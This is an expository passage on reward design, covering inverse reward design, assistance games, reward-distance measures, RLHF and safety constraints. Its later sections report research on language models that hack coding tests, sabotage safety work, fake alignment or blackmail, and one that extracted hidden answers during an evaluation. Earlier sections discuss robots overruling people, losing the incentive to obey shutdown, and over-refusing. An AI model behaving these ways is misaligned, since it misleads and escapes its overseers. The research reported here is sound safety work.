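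Asking people can be easier than moving windows. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short pieces of behaviour leave much less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. The manager could compare one step between the speakers with one step along an empty corridor, with no windows in either. If she doesn't object to interruptions, she picks each equally often, and if the penalty is 6.2, she almost always picks the corridor. Picking the corridor five times in a row favours the penalty over no objection by about 32 to 1. In theory, unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible step, but only if her mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly.

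When no more data are available, the designer can limit the possible loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits, then act as if it were the true one. They instead choose the policy $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss:

$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

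where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from using $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

Suppose a third building has no windows, so the penalty could be anything from 0 to 6.2. Crossing loses at most 2.2 points compared with the best choice, and going around loses at most 4. The best mixture is to cross on 65% of deliveries and go around on the rest, which limits the expected loss to 1.4 points whatever the penalty. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the uninformativeness of the data. If it is too large, the designer needs more data.

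The rule protects against every kind of lost points, so it doesn't necessarily produce polite behavior. If the possible penalties went up to 100, the agent would cross on only 4% of deliveries. The rule also takes the set $\mathcal{R}$ as given, but a wrong model of people can leave the true reward outside that set.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied similar reasoning to rewards that designers write by hand. Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that a designer chose a reward because it led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. If $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really wants, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of a robot trained on $\tilde w$ in her test environment, then

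$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

where $\beta$ measures how good she is at choosing. Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$.

In an example from "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava because her test environment has none. When lava later appears, her reward, taken literally, gives the robot no reason to avoid it.

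Suppose she could have written one of two rewards, and that $\beta = 1$. A robot trained on the first crosses no grass, and a robot trained on the second crosses five cells of it. She wrote the first. The probability of this choice is $1/(1 + e^{-5})$, or 0.993, if she really loses 1 point for each grass cell, and 0.007 if she gains 1 point instead. Her choice is good evidence that she dislikes grass. Neither robot would have met any lava, so her view of lava doesn't affect the probability of her choice, and the robot's uncertainty about lava does not change.

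The robot also has to plan cautiously. If a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, its average value is 0. A short route that crosses one lava cell and earns 16 points elsewhere therefore beats a safe route worth 12 on average. But in the worst case the lava route earns only 6, so a robot that compares worst cases takes the safe route. In simulated tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such cautious robots avoided lava far more often than robots that took the written reward literally.

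The robot is just as cautious about harmless novelties. If someone lays a carpet in the office that wasn't in the test environment, the robot may refuse to cross it, because it has no more reason to trust the carpet than the lava. Somebody then has to tell it that carpets are fine. The method also depends on features that distinguish lava from dirt. If the robot's sensors register both as "reddish ground", it won't detect that the lava is new.

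### Assistance games

Inverse reward design learns from a reward written in advance, whereas the robot in an assistance game keeps learning while it works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over possible rewards and updates it based on what the person does. The person can teach deliberately, for example by taking an inconvenient detour to make a preference clear, and the robot has a reason to ask when the answer could change what it does.

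Suppose the robot isn't sure whether the two speakers mind it crossing. Crossing is worth 4 points more than going around if they don't mind, and 10 points less if they do. The robot can cross without asking, or ask the manager and do as she says. The table gives each option's expected gain over always going around.

| Robot's confidence that the speakers don't mind | Cross without asking | Obey a manager who is always right | Obey a manager who is wrong 20% of the time |
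|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

At 70% confidence, the robot does best by obeying either manager. At 95%, it still has a reason to obey the one who is always right, but it would overrule the fallible one because it would attribute most of her refusals to error. This is reasonable if the 95% is accurate. But if the designer's prior is wrong and the speakers usually do mind, the robot will overrule her in just the cases where she is right. At 100%, nothing she says can change its estimate, because Bayes' theorem never raises a probability of zero.

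The assistance game therefore depends on the prior and on a model of human error, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour alone. They warn that a robot serving the preferences of a person it considers irrational would have a reason to take control away from that person. In 2017, Ryan Carey described cases in which errors in the robot's set of possible rewards remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems whose obedience to shutdown commands depends on weaker assumptions, so that a mistake in the prior doesn't also disable the means of correcting it.

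## Testing a reward function and the agent trained on it

A designer can test the reward function that her penalties, features and priors produce, even though she can't be certain they are right. Much of this testing is arithmetic that she can do before training anything.

### Eight checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight "sanity checks" for a reward function. Failing any of the first four in the table reveals a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning. Only the check for loopholes needs a trained agent.

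| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Preference order | The reward scores one run above another that everybody agrees is better |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would |
| Loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something undesirable that raises their return |
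| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent performed well |
| Incomplete description | The designer hasn't stated the discount factor, the length of a time step or what ends a run |

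Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 of them shaped the reward, for example by adding a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied more closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward or showed that it left the best policy unchanged.

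The preference check compared staying parked with a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway. Of the nine rewards for which both returns could be calculated, seven scored the crash higher. One of the seven, published with the CARLA driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck. A car that crashes after 500 metres gets about 501 points, while a parked car gets 0. Completing the full kilometre earns 1,003 points, so the reward still favours safe driving when the car is capable of it, but the wrong preference matters when the car might not finish safely.

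The same check works on whole policies. If a taxi's reward is proportional to its progress, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, even though most passengers would choose the second.

### How many crashes a reward permits

An indifference point is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Suppose a car completes its drive with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes. The two options are equal when

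$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

The left side is the number of successful drives per crash.

One published reward for crossing a road junction gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, so a success returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that stays still until the 20-second limit gets −1. Compared with staying still, a success gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1, so driving and waiting score equally at 9.1/1.8, or about 5 successful crossings per crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores higher than waiting as long as the car crashes less than once every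 110 metres.

The most cautious of the nine rewards has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed, and its indifference point is one crash every 1.02 kilometres. (The paper's appendix lists the crash's return as −515.71, which omits the car's speed, but the final result matches the return with speed included, about −2,342.) By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 1/2,000 as often. To match even those drivers' crash rate, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

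These figures show how high the crash risk can be before a reward function favors not driving, when that is the only alternative. They don't predict how often a trained car crashes, because a car that can avoid a crash with little loss of reward will still do so. The figures also depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, though Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions.

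Designers have a practical reason to keep penalties small, since an agent that loses 180,000 points per crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They also suggest expressing every term of the reward in money, which would give designers an outside reference for the size of the penalty. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, one death would equal 1.16 million deliveries if each delivery were worth $10. A manager who refuses to trade deaths for deliveries at any rate would still want a constraint.

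A single collision penalty can fail to reflect the severity of a crash. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that many driving rewards penalise a slow scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. They call for a standard framework for validating rewards.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Suppose a designer has learned one reward from the day staff and another from the night staff. Subtracting one from the other tells her little, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its numbers without changing the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both changes, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward to a standard form:

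$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. These averages cancel any shaping term in $R$. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

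For example, the delivery robot can wait between jobs in its charging bay, in an empty hall or between the two speakers, and can move from any of these places to any other. The true reward for a step is 2 if it ends in the charging bay, 1 if it ends in the hall and 0 if it ends between the speakers. A learned reward gives 2, 0 and 1 for the same places. Because both rewards depend only on where a step ends, the standard form subtracts each reward's average, which leaves (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). If the coverage includes all steps equally, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5.

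Test runs would not reveal this error, because the robot waits in the bay under both rewards. If another robot is using the bay, the robot with the learned reward will wait between the speakers, the worst of the three places.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from training on the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

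$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

$K$ is large if either policy often takes steps that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound holds even in a building with different transitions if the coverage is adequate, but it is very loose. For the three waiting places, with a discount factor of 0.9, $K$ is 9 and the bound is more than 900 points, although no policy can lose more than 20. To guarantee a loss below 1 point, the distance would have to be about 0.0005.

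In practice, EPIC is more informative than its bound. Gleave and colleagues tested it on a simulated maze, where an agent must move around a wall to reach a goal. The table shows four of the rewards they compared with the true one. The coverage came from either random movement or a mixture of random and expert movement.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return after training |
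|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons between runs | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned by adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The adversarial IRL result shows a danger of testing only the policy trained alongside a reward. That policy scored −5.4, close to the expert's score, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward failed badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable only for the steps the original policy took.

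Mirage is a reward function designed to make the distance fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so the distance was small until the data included expert runs, which often got past the wall. A small distance therefore gives little assurance about states the data rarely covers.

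EPIC's random draws can also include impossible steps, such as a jump from one floor to another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on steps so unlike its training data, and proposes DARD, a distance that accounts for the environment's transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards from a small sample of steps.

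The strongest guarantee comes from a family of distances called STARC. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also ignore differences in how a reward is split between the possible outcomes of an action, as in the example of the slipping wheels. The resulting distance $d$ is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. If the second reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, the true loss from switching to $\pi_2$ is limited by

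$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)d$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. This covers every change that the second reward approves of, including those that happen partway through training. A matching lower bound means that a large distance always comes with some change that does real harm.

On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. However, in a simulated robot-arm task where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance by sampling, the estimate for two equivalent rewards was about 0.9. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, so they may help a designer choose between candidates even when the estimated distances are inaccurate.

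All these distances require a reference to compare the reward with, and nobody has the true reward outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues propose grouping rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups more. This can catch a mistake specific to one method but won't catch one that the methods share, such as a missing feature for the coffee machine that attracts people to the long route.

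### Why almost every reward can be hacked

The reward an agent trains on is often called a proxy, because it stands in for a true reward that nobody has written down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

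Improving the proxy return could then make things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of two fixed cleaning plans, even though it leaves out the kitchen.

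But this proxy becomes hackable when the robot can choose at random. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 1 point on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. Cleaning the attic on half of all days and nothing on the rest scores 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Random policies can exchange any amount of one outcome for any amount of another, so the proxy must have the same exchange rates as the true reward. The result still holds if we consider only policies close to the best one for the proxy. For a finite set of policies, such as those that never randomise, there is always an unhackable proxy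 that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor trivial.

The theorem is a good reason to distrust any claim that a simplified reward is safe to optimise without limit. It is less useful as a practical test because nearly every reward fails it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, since training may never find the harmful policies. They recommend validating the trained policy before using it.

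*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already do the job, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition, hacking is possible if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

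$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the true reward subtracts 6 points for each crossing between the speakers, so the short route is worth 10 and the long one 12. Staff take the long route 9 times in 10, for an average of 11.8. The robot's proxy reward omits the penalty, so it values the short route at 16. Over all the recorded steps that staff take, the two rewards correlate at 0.995, because they differ only on the rare crossings. But a robot trained on the proxy takes the short route every time, so it always includes the one step where the proxy is wrong, and its true return is 10, below the staff average.

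*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its corrected reward can't be hacked in this sense. This guarantees performance at least as good as the reference policy's, which is little help if the reference policy is poor.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues built flawed proxy reward functions by hand for several environments. According to Skalse and colleagues, training agents on these proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Pan and colleagues also found capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changed and its true return dropped sharply while its proxy return kept rising.

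The delivery robot can show the same pattern. If it has explored too little to know any route but the long one, its proxy and true returns are both 12. Once it finds the short route, the proxy return rises to 16 and the true return drops to 10. The error was in the reward from the start, but the weaker robot couldn't exploit it. A designer who improves the training algorithm or gives the robot new abilities therefore has to repeat the tests, even if the reward is the same.

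### Tuning by trial and error

Designers often choose a reward, train an agent, dislike the result, adjust the reward and try again. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had worked this way.

The resulting reward may suit only the algorithm that the designer used. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in computational experiments that a reward can overfit to a learning algorithm and its settings, and they found similar evidence when observing experts design rewards. A reward can also overfit to the length of training. The building manager's potential of −100 between the speakers seemed to make the robot polite after three trips, but after eleven the robot preferred the short route again. A designer who stopped each trial after five trips would have approved the potential.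 Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, which would make this mistake more likely.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each action on its own, although the agent maximises the total reward. For example, a designer might give 1 point for each step along the quiet corridor, −1 for a step between the speakers and 5 for a delivery. Each number seems sensible, but a robot that walks up and down the quiet corridor for 100 steps earns 100 points, while one that delivers by the long route earns 12 at most.

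Knox and colleagues accept tuning in two cases. The designer may tune a separate shaping term, which is only a training aid. She may also change the reward itself if an agent's behaviour has taught her something about what she wants, for example, that people don't mind being interrupted during a fire alarm. Retraining with a different algorithm is a simple check for overfitting.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

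An agent can behave badly even if its reward is correct, because it may learn a different goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still run and jump well, but it had learned to reach the end instead of the coin.

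Suppose the delivery robot loses 6 points for passing between two people talking, wherever they stand. If they always stand on a blue carpet in training, the robot may learn to avoid the carpet instead. In a building where people talk by the window, it would then pass between them and detour around an empty carpet. None of the checks on the reward function can detect this, because the reward function is correct.

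The designer can distinguish this failure from a wrong reward by scoring the bad run with the reward used in training. If the robot crosses by the window and scores 10 points when 12 were available, the reward correctly gave the mistake a lower score. The designer then needs more varied training, with people standing in different places. If the bad run gets the highest available score, she has to change the reward.

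### A test procedure for the delivery robot

Before seeing any agent behave, the designer writes down pairs of runs for which people agree on the better one. She then calculates the return of each run. The table shows these returns for two values of the penalty per crossing.

| What people prefer | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| A 4-step detour to crossing | 12 against 10: correct | 12 against −384: correct |
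| Crossing to declining, if the long route takes 30 steps | 10 against 0: correct | −384 against 0: wrong |
| Crossing to a 4-step detour, during a fire alarm | 10 against 12: wrong | −384 against 12: wrong |
| Declining to delivering by the long route and injuring somebody | 0 against 12: wrong | 0 against 12: wrong |

The second pair rules out the penalty of 400. The last two show that the reward needs terms for the alarm and for injuries, because no change to the crossing penalty can replace them.

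She then calculates the indifference points. Suppose she adds a penalty of 1,000 for an injury, and an injury halfway along the long route ends the run. That run returns −1,004, a delivery returns 12 and declining returns 0. About 84 deliveries therefore offset one injury, making the total return roughly the same as if the agent had declined every run. If she would accept no more than one injury per 100,000 deliveries, the penalty has to be about 1.2 million. Rather than set a penalty that large, she may prefer to ban actions that could injure somebody.

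She then trains several agents, using at least two algorithms and different random starts, and tests them with exploration switched off in buildings they haven't seen. Each test building should separate two things that always went together in training, because a building that looks new but keeps all the old coincidences would be a weak test. For instance, people should talk away from the carpet, and the carpet should sometimes be empty. She should also include a longer detour, a door the robot can close and an occupied charging bay.

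Finally, she reports the task return without penalties, the number of completed deliveries and the number of each kind of violation separately, because a combined score can hide large differences in behavior. With a penalty of 6, a robot that always crosses averages 10 points and interrupts people on every trip. A robot that always goes around but declines one job in six also averages 10 points, and it never interrupts anyone.

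The number of test runs belongs in the report too. A robot that crosses on 1% of deliveries still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 deliveries without a crossing, so 300 runs without one are good evidence only that the rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that injuries happen less than once in 100,000 deliveries, she would need about 300,000 runs without an injury. Most of these would have to be simulated, so the result would depend on how well the simulator represents people.

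## Safety terms and learned rewards in the training of language models

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a medical question comparable to the points that the delivery robot's designer could assign to steps and deliveries. Developers of language models therefore learn part of the reward from people, write part of it by hand, and sometimes add a separate limit. Most of the robot's problems also occur in this setting.

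*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process with the reward missing. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The transitions are known and certain, because adding a given token to the same text always produces the same result. Developers therefore avoid some of the difficulty that IRL has with unknown environments, unless the model uses tools whose results it can't predict.

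### A reward learned from comparisons

Developers usually begin with demonstrations, which are good answers written by people that the model learns to predict token by token. The model's errors can compound, because one odd token leads to text unlike anything in the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar cite a worst-case bound on mistakes that grows with the square of the reply's length. Leaving aside a constant, an error rate of 0.1% per token gives a bound of 250 mistakes in a 500-token reply. If an expert can also correct the model's own attempts, the bound falls to 0.5 mistakes.

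Writing good answers is slow, and most people find it easier to pick the better of two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices. For a prompt $x$, a rater prefers reply $y^+$ to reply $y^-$, and a neural network called the reward model gives each reply a score $r$. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which MORAL also used for its questions about pairs of runs. Only the gap between the two scores matters:

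$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If nine raters in ten prefer an answer that admits uncertainty to one that bluffs, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points. The same logarithm appeared in the robot's inferred penalty.

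Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as a form of IRL, since both infer a reward from human choices and then train on it. They differ mainly in their data. A courier who walks around a conversation takes extra steps to be polite, so the detour shows roughly how much she values the courtesy. A rater gives up nothing by preferring one reply and usually doesn't live with its consequences, so the comparison mainly records which reply looked better. However, a rater can recognise a better answer than she could have written, so the model isn't limited to the skill of its demonstrators.

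Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 100 points to the score of every reply to the same prompt changes none of the predicted choices. This is harmless when the model only has to choose among replies to that prompt, but it is a problem if the designer wants to set a limit on the score.

A single reward model also averages over raters who disagree, much as happened with the pooled driving data. Sun and van der Schaar describe several remedies, such as splitting the reward into components that people weight differently, or training for the group that the model serves worst.

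The second stage of RLHF trains the language model on the learned scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This is the maximum entropy formula again, with the starting model's probabilities as the baseline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts this relation to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Sun and van der Schaar consider DPO the more stable choice, though a carefully tuned reward model can outperform it.

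### A harm score under a limit

Raters who compare responses on a single overall scale have to weigh helpfulness against harm in each comparison. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, separated the two by using one model that learns helpfulness and another that learns a cost $c$ from judgements about harm. Training then maximises expected helpfulness under a limit on the expected cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process.

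Because comparisons alone would leave the zero point of the cost arbitrary, raters also label each reply as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss for training the cost model:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(c(y_1) - c(y_2))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_1 c(y_1)) + \log\sigma(s_2 c(y_2))\big]$$

Reply $y_1$ is the more harmful of the two, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term trains the network to identify the more harmful reply. The second pushes the cost of unsafe replies above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, so a limit on the cost can separate safe replies from unsafe ones.

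Safe RLHF enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which it adjusts using a moving average of recent costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

### Refusing too much and too little

Suppose a parent asks a model how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler, and someone else asks it for a message that will trick a pensioner into revealing her bank password. A full answer to the parent scores 8 for helpfulness and, because it mentions an overdose, 1 for harm. The scam message scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harm. Refusing either request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harm. The reward is helpfulness minus a penalty weight times harm.

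| Penalty weight | Answer the parent | Write the scam | Refuse | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 | Answers both: under-refusal |
| 4 | 4 | −7 | 1 | Answers only the parent |
| 10 | −2 | −31 | 1 | Refuses both: over-refusal |

Any weight between 2 and 7 gives the right result. If the scammer instead asks for the same message as dialogue in a novel, the harm score drops to 1. The weight would then have to be above 8 for the model to refuse the scammer and below 7 for it to help the parent, so only a better harm score can fix the problem. At a weight of 7.5, for example, the model turns the parent away and writes the scam.

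The result also depends on the starting model. With a weight of 4 and $\beta = 1$, answering the parent is worth 3 points more than refusing. A starting model that answers half of such questions ends up answering 95% of them. One that answers 10% ends up answering 69%, so nearly a third of parents still get a refusal even though the penalty is right.

With a limit on average harm, the model's behavior depends on the mix of requests. Suppose the limit is 0.5, ignoring the pull toward the starting model. If 90% of requests come from parents, answering all of them would bring average harm to 0.9, so the model refuses 44% of them. If 90% come from scammers, helping every parent adds only 0.1, so the model also writes 11% of the scams, which brings average harm up to the limit.

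Because Safe RLHF's costs are signed and its limit applies to their average, replies can also offset one another. With a limit of zero, three replies with a cost of −1 cancel out one with a cost of 3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs instead of its mean. Neither helps with the novel, because both still depend on the cost model's scores.

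### Written rules and automatic graders

Raters with vague instructions may mark any reply to a delicate question as unsafe, and a model trained on their choices becomes overly cautious or judgmental. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) relied more on written rules, such as one that refusals shouldn't be judgmental. A language model grades each reply against the rules, and the grades feed into the reward. If the safety policy changes, the developers can edit a rule instead of collecting new comparisons.

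In the example, a rule could subtract 2 points from a refusal that lectures the user. At a weight of 4, a plain refusal of the scam scores 1, a lecture scores −1 and compliance scores −7. Both refusals still score higher than compliance, so the rule changes only how the model refuses.

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI reported an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, so a high score requires doing well on both. A rubric works much like a set of rules, as a checklist that a grader fills in for each reply. Rules and rubrics have the usual weakness of hand-designed reward terms. A grader also has a problem that a bumper sensor doesn't, because good phrasing may sway its grades.

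For mathematics and programming, developers can often check the result instead. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned from signals that marked its answers right or wrong. OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that it trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes language-model graders that score transcripts from the training of recent OpenAI models to help determine the reward.

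A rising test score is weak evidence that the reward is well designed. Sun and van der Schaar report studies in which even spurious reward signals improved mathematical performance considerably, apparently because the models settled into more effective answer formats.

### When a model learns to fool its tests

A program can pass its tests without solving the problem. If the tests supply the reward, a model that finds a way around them is reward hacking, like the agent that walked in circles to collect points. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that such hacks are no longer just local bugs, because the models can reason about how developers evaluate them.

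In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that learning to cheat on training tasks can lead to broader misbehavior. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned, although the training tasks involved none of this. The most reliable mitigation they tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

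Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect test cases. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by exiting before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected outputs. They then measured misbehaviour outside programming. An automated auditor ran 101 kinds of conversation, and two staged scenarios gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for a violation or to blackmail somebody who was about to install a monitoring system.

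The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training, and their misalignment scores rose as the cheating began. The scores did not rise in runs that never discovered the cheats, and they also stayed low in a version of the tasks without the loopholes. With an inoculation prompt, the models still cheated, but their scores on the other tests were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat.

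The prompt probably works because cheating with permission doesn't teach the model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. But it may not work everywhere. Golechha and colleagues (2026) built similar environments and found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix loopholes. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view in debates. After it learned to cheat, however, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without training on the documents. A designer who only asked the model about its views would have thought the intervention had worked.

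These experiments made honest success very hard and pointed the model towards the cheats, so they don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. But they give designers a reason to test conduct well outside the task with the faulty reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) suggests that an early warning may be possible. Across training checkpoints, a signal measured on coding tasks accounted for 77% of the variation in misalignment outside those tasks, and it began to rise about 45 steps before the misalignment did. Since both rise during training, the signal's earlier rise is better evidence than the correlation, though it doesn't prove that one causes the other.

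### The score depends on how one counts cheating

Cheating also distorts the measurements that developers and outsiders rely on. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

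| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

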